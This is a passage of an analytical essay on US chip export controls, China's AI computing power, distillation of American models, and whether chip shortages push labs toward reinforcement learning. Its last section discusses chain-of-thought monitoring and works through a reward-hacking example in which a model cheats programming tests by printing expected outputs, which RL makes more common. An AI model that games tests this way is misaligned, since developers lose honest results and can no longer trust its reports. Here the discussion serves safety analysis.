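The smaller lab's wait depends on how fast methods improve. A sixfold gain takes about 16 months at Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year, and about 21 months at the slower rate that Lin and Heim use. Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by less than either figure. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

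Part of the difference arises because Chinese labs have kept adding chips, unlike the smaller lab in the example, which never buys another. A country's total number of chips is also a poor guide to any one training run, since V3 needed only 2,048. But Chinese labs also had help from smuggled chips, chips they rented abroad and the outputs of American models.

### Where China's computing power came from

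ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most complete public count, covering purchases and production up to about the start of 2026. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
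| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, slightly more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from smuggling or renting. The total was roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. ChinaTalk reached about the same total by working backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use. That agreement lends the total some support, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

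The unit also makes some chips look weaker than they are. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

### Smuggled chips

US prosecutors and journalists have documented many smuggling cases, though courts have yet to rule on most of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total from public allegations in 2024 and 2025 at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, with two cases making up almost nine-tenths of that.

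In the larger case, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, although other passages suggest that most of the servers went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap doesn't prove that chips were smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found signs of diversion in public records from one six-month period and thinks its count almost certainly understates the problem.

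Most smuggling presumably never becomes public, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It scaled up the known diversions, assuming that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of them, with 25% as the middle value, and got 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and got 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI based its grey-market model on CNAS's, so the two organizations' estimates are not fully independent.

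Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so if the chips were all B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the same power would support closer to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower number is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, though SemiAnalysis also counts most of 2026.

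SemiAnalysis supports the figure partly with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it seems, because China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can sell without a licence.

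The prices are better evidence. Servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia to China averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much, even though the average includes ordinary servers. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these shipments at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

But $11 billion accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. At two kilowatts per chip, the chips would use 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes and the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The company believes that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which these Asian figures don't include.

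Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a more modest estimate based on trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion in servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports, a gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a researcher who tracks AI chips told Bloomberg that smuggling seemed to peak between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then decline. The researcher couldn't tell whether the rules were working or the smugglers had become better at hiding. The rising prices reported by SemiAnalysis suggest that smuggling didn't decline, but a higher average price can also mean fewer, more powerful machines.

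Large-scale smuggling therefore almost certainly happened. The evidence doesn't settle whether it supplied a tenth of China's computing power or closer to half.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting was legal until November 2026, so Chinese companies had less reason to hide it, but cloud providers still don't publish how much computing power they rent to each customer. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. It estimates the total at about a million H100-equivalents, mostly in Southeast Asian data centres. That estimate depends most on the size of one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

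Renting was also growing quickly. Rented computing power was expected to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised by the Russian site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), three weeks before the new rule. That would have matched ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's computing power in early 2026.

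Chinese labs could probably use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. Training needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers who start and monitor the run can be thousands of kilometres away. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies did train models this way. Tencent's reaction to the November rule also suggests that rented chips had been important for training.

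### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. R1's first training stage showed that even a few thousand good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. If the examples come from another company's model, that company has already paid for the experiments and reinforcement learning behind them.

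In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In April, a House committee on China called this highly likely. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

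These figures come from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with all three labs. They also don't measure how much the exchanges improved any model. DeepSeek allegedly had less than a fifth as many exchanges as the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1.

DeepSeek has acknowledged only that some OpenAI answers happened to be in its web data. It told *Nature*'s referees that it didn't train R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. That denial is narrower than the accusations, because it doesn't cover other kinds of examples, other companies' models or anything DeepSeek trained later.

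Distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leading models than for overtaking them. A Chinese lab can't collect a model's outputs until it has access to the model, and a model trained on those outputs rarely outperforms the original at the tasks it learned from them. The method could keep Chinese labs a few months behind with much less computing power than they would otherwise need. In November 2026, American labs and the US government moved to restrict distillation, at the same time as the crackdown on smuggling and renting chips.

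### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in months depends on how it is measured. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 108 in July. The Chinese model has beaten the January model, so it is at most six months behind. It comes close to the May model but doesn't match it, so it is at least two months behind. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of a little under three months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three approaches in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but prefers to fit smooth curves through the scores, because labs release models at irregular intervals.

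Epoch AI's seven-month average used data up to about January 2026. For later months, it found that the best models with downloadable weights were four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, but the four-month gap isn't a direct comparison of China and the United States.

Other organisations report the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. The Stanford AI Index put it at 2.7% in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had reached a record low of about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Stanford and Bloomberg figures for the spring differ by a factor of three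 or more, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which tests were used. Small differences in score can also hide large differences in ability when most models already answer most questions correctly.

Moonshot's recent models are the best evidence that Chinese labs had nearly caught up on some tasks. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 was comparable overall to the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a set of realistic office tasks. Its article, *Kimi K3*, also reports that the model averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A model that needs less computing power per token can still be expensive to run if it writes many tokens.

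Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index.

The gap was much wider on cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government testers ran soon after K3's release, using tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Chinese labs may have concentrated on the coding and office work that customers pay for. Popular benchmarks may also make the labs look closer to the frontier than they are.

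### How large is the gap in chips?

The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Counting by owner rather than location, it estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

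Chinese production is too small to change this soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Each performs about a seventh as much computation as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total computing power would be roughly 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, cited in a Hudson Institute paper, estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much computing power as the United States. This figure is lower mainly because it assumes that Huawei will make fewer or weaker chips, and because the American total includes chips from designers other than Nvidia.

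Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner can't fit as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can, because US controls keep the lithography machines needed to do so out of China. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, vertical stacking and systems that connect thousands of chips, but Nvidia is also making its chips larger and expects to start stacking two years before Huawei.

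Chinese models can be only four to seven months behind American ones despite a sevenfold gap in chips. At the rates of progress given earlier, sevenfold better methods would take 17 to 22 months to develop. Efficient methods probably help explain why the models aren't further behind, but nobody has published a breakdown of how much came from them and how much from distillation, rented chips or using a larger share of the available chips for training, while American labs use many of theirs to serve customers.

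### What changed in November 2026

The November rule partly tests how much Chinese labs depended on foreign chips, because it restricted renting and sales to Southeast Asia at the same time. Within days, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data centres there, according to Nanos and colleagues. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies from the region to the Entity List. Shipments to China of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, also stopped.

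Tencent's executives gave the clearest account of the effects. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said the cloud business is unaffected because it mainly runs finished models, which needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent doesn't lack money, as its capital spending had risen more than sixfold in a year, to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter.

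Alibaba warned that growth in its cloud revenue could slow from 53% to 30–45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know how the rule would affect its Qwen models. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, could already support training very large models, and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the stock exchange, so it has an interest in sounding confident. Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, has reportedly delayed its next model because of the restrictions.

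This evidence is all about plans, since no Chinese lab has yet trained and released a large model under the new rule. Some forecasts are already more pessimistic for China. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper figure.

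Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, models two scenarios for how the gap might develop between all the AI computing power installed in the United States and everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the "transactional" scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent chips from large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States strictly enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s.

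| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. If better methods were the only way to catch up, that would add six months to China's delay at Amodei's rate of progress, or eight months at Lin and Heim's. Parekh forecasts somewhat less, at three to six extra months.

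Under strict enforcement, the size of the gap in 2030 depends mainly on Chinese chip production, most of it Huawei's. The gap would be 17-fold if production is low and fivefold if it is high. Production matters less in the transactional scenario because Chinese firms can rent what they can't make. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two scenarios, since the White House may fear Chinese retaliation too much to enforce the rules fully.

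### Do tighter controls slow China down or make it self-reliant?

Most analysts on both sides expect Chinese labs to slow down in the next year or two. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese chips can run some models but training the best ones still requires the most advanced processors. Sun expects companies that only make models, such as Zhipu AI and Moonshot, to suffer most, and thinks DeepSeek may cope better because it has designed its software around scarce hardware and already uses Huawei chips. Even the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the industry expert Xiang Ligang as saying the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time". That article, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), puts more weight on China's chances of making AI cheap and widely available.

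People disagree about the later effects of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they push China towards self-reliance and that the United States would do better to keep it dependent on American chips. Lau also predicted that the controls would speed up the development of China's chip industry. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the controls to slow progress now but give Beijing a stronger incentive to develop its own chips.

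The incentive to make chips in China is real, but it was already strong. Beijing had banned imports of the H20 to push buyers towards Chinese chips, and Huawei had been organising thousands of suppliers since at least early 2025. Strengthening the incentive helps only if a lack of demand or investment is limiting production. Somala and Bye think production is limited more by memory and by lithography machines, which China probably can't replace before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028. Xiang also names advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. But a guaranteed market pays for research that might remove these limits, and Chinese suppliers of goods restricted in 2007 patented far more afterwards.

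Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough comparison. If Huang is entirely right about incentives, strict controls lead to strong Chinese chip production and a transactional policy leads to weak production. The American lead in computing power in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would have been larger under strict controls. Judged on computing power alone, controls would backfire only if the damage came after 2030, when a self-sufficient Chinese industry might keep growing without American chips. If Chinese production would grow strongly under either policy, the lead in 2030 is fivefold with strict controls and threefold without them.

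## Does a shortage of chips push labs away from training on human examples?

DeepSeek became famous both for training cheaply and for training R1-Zero to reason without human-written solutions. The pure RL used for R1-Zero mainly saves human work, which export controls don't make scarce, and it uses more computing power than training a model to copy examples. A shortage of chips is therefore not in itself a reason to drop human examples.

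### What pure RL saves

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours. That is 3.8% of the 2.664 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for V3's pretraining, or 3.6% of the 2.788 million for all of V3's training.

Training R1-Zero took little chip time compared with pretraining, but much more than supervised fine-tuning. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 average 5,355 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, for a total of 4.3 billion. At V3's pretraining speed, one pass over them would take under 800 chip-hours, and DeepSeek made two or three passes. R1-Zero's training therefore took roughly 50 times as much chip time as fine-tuning the same base model on those examples.

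Most of the extra compute in RL goes into writing the attempts. Zhang and colleagues count $6N$ operations per token for imitation, where $N$ is the number of parameters. RL needs another $2N$ to write each token, and sometimes $2N$ more to compare it with a reference copy of the model, so the arithmetic per token rises by at most two-thirds. But R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers, more than six times the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set, and chips run far below their peak speed while generating text.

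Training without human examples can save much more in labour than it costs in chips. If experts spent an hour on a worked solution to each of R1-Zero's 80,000 questions, at $50 an hour, the solutions would cost $4 million, about 20 times the $202,000 that DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero's chips. The advantage nearly disappears if a lab needs only a few thousand examples, as in R1's first training stage. At the same rate, 5,000 solutions would cost $250,000.

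Pure RL still needs people to supply questions, answer keys and tests. For R1's data, DeepSeek collected about 7,700 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their official tests, so it had an earlier model write programs to generate test cases. It then used correct contest submissions to throw out faulty tests and incorrect ones to find the tests that caught mistakes.

DeepSeek has since handed much of this work to models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how one AI agent designs a task from a public code repository and a second builds the environment and the tests. Several others then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also trains its model to design better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that grades answers no fixed rule can check, using written criteria and few human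 annotations. Both methods replace human labour with more computing.

Pure RL can also save time. A hundred people working full-time would need about five months to write 80,000 solutions at an hour each. R1-Zero's run took just over eight days, with 650 rounds of answers at about 18 minutes each. More chips would not have shortened it much, because a model has to write tokens one after another. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens a second. At that speed, the longest answer allowed for most of the run would take 11 of the 18 minutes in a round. Rounds take longer when answers are slow to check, which is why DeepSeek made little use of RL on software engineering for R1.

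Export controls make computing power scarcer in China but do not affect wages. If labs try to save whatever is scarce, they should use more human work per chip, which means training on more human examples. DeepSeek did the opposite with R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning (RL) instead of human examples after pretraining. This was feasible because RL needed so little compute compared with pretraining.

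### RL's growing share of compute

RL has since become a bigger expense. V3.2's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining. RL was only part of that, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a lot of it. DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search. It then trained the final model on their outputs, followed by thousands more steps of RL. The agent tasks alone included more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

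American labs publish little about how they divide their compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which would be a far larger share of compute than DeepSeek spent on it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also lists too little computing power for post-training as one of three main weaknesses of open models, and says it limits their performance on hard tasks. The open-model developers it names are MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu AI, all Chinese. If a chip shortage pushed labs towards reinforcement learning, these labs should have been spending heavily on it. DeepSeek doesn't say why they weren't, but a lack of chips is one plausible reason.

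More reinforcement learning (RL) would probably have improved DeepSeek's model further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that scores on programming tasks keep rising as RL continues, and that DeepSeek ran millions of simulated computers at once for the model to practise on. A lab in this position can use every extra chip, so a shortage limits how much RL it can do.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

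The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gets less efficient as tasks get longer. He compares how much information different kinds of training give a model.

In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token at every position. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a trained model can already guess most of it, so each token tells it only about 3 bits. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model finds out one thing per attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

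$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in 16, it is 0.34.

An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model might need a million tokens, which would make the gap 100 times wider. The growing length of attempts matters more than the size of the gap. If the gap stayed constant, RL would use a lot of compute but would still improve with scale as well as before. Because the newest tasks need longer attempts, each further bit takes more compute than the last.

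R1-Zero supports this argument only in part. Its 5.3 million answers could have given it at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. That is around 50 bits per chip-hour, compared with about 17 million for V3's pretraining at Ord's figure of 3 bits per token. Yet this information was enough to raise the model's AIME score fivefold, because knowing whether a solution is correct is far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a web page.

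Ord accepts that some information is worth much more than the rest, and that rewards for partial success could provide more than one bit. He suspects RL's drawback is that a model gets much better at the tasks it practises but gains little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody specifically chose.

The compute needed for further gains may also be a problem. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer questions. RL compute could grow that fast at first only because it started so small. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how RL scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Cheaper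 methods would help a lab with few chips, but they would help with imitation too.

### Where a small budget does the most good

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on machine-made examples of looking ahead, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of a puzzle right.

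When compute was limited, using almost all of it for pretraining gave the best results. Starting RL earlier left more compute for it, but this didn't make up for the weaker starting model. As compute grew, pretraining brought smaller gains and RL became more worthwhile. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32%. A formula fitted to these results gives the same trend when model size can also vary.

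These results suggest that a lab with fewer chips should devote a smaller share of its training to RL and a larger share to imitating human play. But even the longest pretraining run in the chess experiments used about 50,000 times less compute than V3's, so the percentages won't apply at V3's scale.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small budgets but a different one for large ones. In its simplified mathematical model of training, pretraining always gets the largest share of compute, while the best share for RL rises and then falls as the total budget grows. If real labs are already past the peak, a modest cut in chips would raise RL's best share. Nobody has shown where the peak would be for a model like V3. In the mathematical model, RL's best share is also larger when the steps in worked examples contain more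 errors, which fits DeepSeek's view that human solutions leave out useful checking.

### Copying a stronger model

A lab that wants to avoid the expense of human-written solutions can also distil a stronger model. DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps, with settings close to R1-Zero's. It fine-tuned another copy, without any RL, on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, most of them written by a version of R1.

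| Test | Trained by RL | Trained on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers (%) | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The copy trained on R1's examples did better on every test and needed much less computing. Training a model of this size for two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed V3's chips sustained in pretraining, that would take under 2,000 chip-hours, or less than $4,000 at DeepSeek's usual price of $2 an hour.

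The comparison leaves out the computing needed to build the stronger model. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero, R1 and the supervised examples, on top of V3's pretraining. Distillation saves a lab a lot of computing only if it doesn't have to build its own R1 first. Other labs don't have to, because DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download and use.

Ord's measure of information may explain why distillation works so well. A model that copies R1 gets something to learn from at every token, as in pretraining, and R1's text already contains the checking and backtracking that R1 learned through RL. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more RL.

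Through distillation, a chip shortage could move labs from human examples to machine-generated ones without any increase in RL. A lab that distills R1 does without most human-written reasoning, but it still trains by imitation. Some human influence would remain, because people rewrote or checked the examples that gave R1 its conversational style.

DeepSeek has moved back towards imitation in its own models. For V4, it trained specialists by supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, as before. But it "entirely replaced" the final stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns from more than ten specialists. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities $p$ that the new model gives to every possible token $v$ with a specialist's probabilities $q$:

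$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

On-policy distillation trains a model to reduce the difference between its predictions and those of a specialist model. As in RL, the model practises on its own attempts, but it gets detailed guidance at every token instead of one reward at the end. V4.1-Flash went through supervised fine-tuning, then RL, then on-policy distillation. The company that made pure RL famous therefore no longer uses it for its main models, although it still uses RL to train the specialists that those models copy.

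### When a shortage favours RL

A chip shortage is most likely to push labs towards RL on tasks where a program can check the answers. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek still relied on human annotation when it trained R1. The grading model it used for V4 may extend RL to more of these tasks, but it needs extra compute.

RL also needs a strong base model. DeepSeek's early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. The models gave longer answers but began to repeat themselves. RL worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A small model can be enough if its pretraining suits the task. In a later test, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME after RL, against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. A lab with too few chips to pretrain a strong base model can start from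 a downloadable one, as DeepSeek did with Qwen.

The kind of chip also matters. The H20, which Chinese companies bought in large numbers, is much better suited to generating the long attempts that RL needs than to pretraining. The November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad is too low for competitive pretraining of a large model, but it would allow the 512 H800s used for R1-Zero. So although a general shortage of compute favours imitation, these rules restrict pretraining more than RL. They restrict fine-tuning on another model's outputs least, because it needs so little compute.

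The remaining condition is that the lab has no stronger model to copy, which the 2026 measures against distillation could affect. If American labs manage to keep their models' outputs away from Chinese competitors, the leading Chinese labs will have few stronger models left to learn from, and will have to develop new abilities through their own RL or pay people for examples. Smaller Chinese labs will be less affected, because they can download and copy models from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Downloading a model also gives a lab the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which on-policy distillation of the kind DeepSeek uses requires and ordinary use of a chatbot doesn't provide.

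Blocking distillation completely will be difficult, because a lab may need only a few thousand examples, as R1's first training stage showed. At the average length of R1's mathematics examples, 5,000 answers contain about 30 million tokens. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its o1 reasoning model in early 2025, so those answers would have cost about $1,800. However, OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning from customers. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI did this because a limited number of examples is enough to copy a reasoning model. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect a model better than limiting how many answers one customer can collect.

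The measures against distillation and the tighter limits on chips have partly opposing effects on how much the leading Chinese labs use RL. Losing access to the outputs of American models gives these labs more reason to use RL, but having fewer chips makes it harder for them to do enough of it.

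## What is at stake for safety when training relies less on human examples?

If a chip shortage moves labs towards RL or away from it, the shift matters for safety only if RL and imitation of human text produce models that behave differently. Some researchers think imitation makes a model easier to align, meaning to make it behave as its developers and users intend. They argue that such a model reasons in language people can read, starts out with human concepts and norms, and doesn't learn from the beginning to maximise a score. Critics answer that imitation also copies human faults, and that checking answers with a fixed rule avoids some of the errors made by models trained to judge them.

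### Why imitation might help

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each token. On a long problem it writes down intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and reads them back, like a person using scratch paper. A model that learned to write from people makes these notes in human language, so developers can read them and look for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for safety. It also says the opportunity may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions could affect it.

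In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, every token counts towards the loss, so a model scores worse if it drifts away from human ways of writing. One concern about RL with a verifiable reward is that only the final answer and perhaps its format count, so a chain of thought that leads to the right answer becomes more likely even if nobody can follow it.

The argument about concepts and norms is that, to predict how people react to a broken promise, a model needs some representation of what a promise is and why breaking one makes people angry. Developers can then refer to the idea in an instruction or a few examples, without defining it in a rule. R1's first training stage is consistent with this argument, since a few thousand conversational examples made V3-Base much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. But a model can represent a norm without acting on it.

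The argument about scores is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a programming task cheat by recognising the tests and printing the expected results, which always passes. The other 99% are honest and pass half the time. A model that imitates this mixture perfectly goes on cheating 1% of the time. Under RL, the average reward is

$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.505.$$

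A cheating attempt scores 0.495 above the average reward, while honest attempts score 0.005 below it on average. Training therefore makes cheating more common, unless the model can learn to make its honest attempts more reliable. The reward does not distinguish the kind of success the developers wanted from cheating.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that supervised fine-tuning makes training easier to interpret and reduces the risk of erratic behaviour, because the model learns by imitating examples that people can inspect.

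### What imitation copies

In the same paper, DeepSeek also gives reasons for doubt, arguing that human-written reasoning introduces cognitive biases and that errors in a set of examples can carry over into the model's behaviour. Pretraining text contains lies, flattery and bad arguments as well as good ones, and a model lowers its loss by predicting all of them. The text is also no longer all written by humans, since the web pages V3 was trained on included answers by OpenAI's models.

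Imitation can also produce reasoning that is readable but misleading. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, and leave out the false starts. A model that copies such solutions learns to write similar explanations, which may not match how it reached its own answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. It distinguishes both from faithfulness, which it does not measure and which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

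Training a model to copy human text mainly helps make its reasoning legible. RL could do more for coverage, meaning how much of the model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought, because it makes a chain of thought more likely when it helps the model reach a correct answer. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer without any reward for length, which suggests the model was using the extra text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RL with verifiable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor as a by-product.

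DeepSeek, by contrast, deliberately designed some of R1's readable style. For tasks such as writing, it told the model to think in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and begin by considering what the user needed. Human annotators checked the results for accuracy, and DeepSeek then trained R1 on them. The tone makes the reasoning pleasant to read but isn't evidence of how the model works.

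The other objection to relying on people concerns rewarding good behaviour that no rule can check. For R1, DeepSeek trained a model to judge helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly from people. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times, shuffling the order of the answers so that V3 wouldn't favour whichever came first, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also made sure that the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones, so that the judge wouldn't just learn to reward length.

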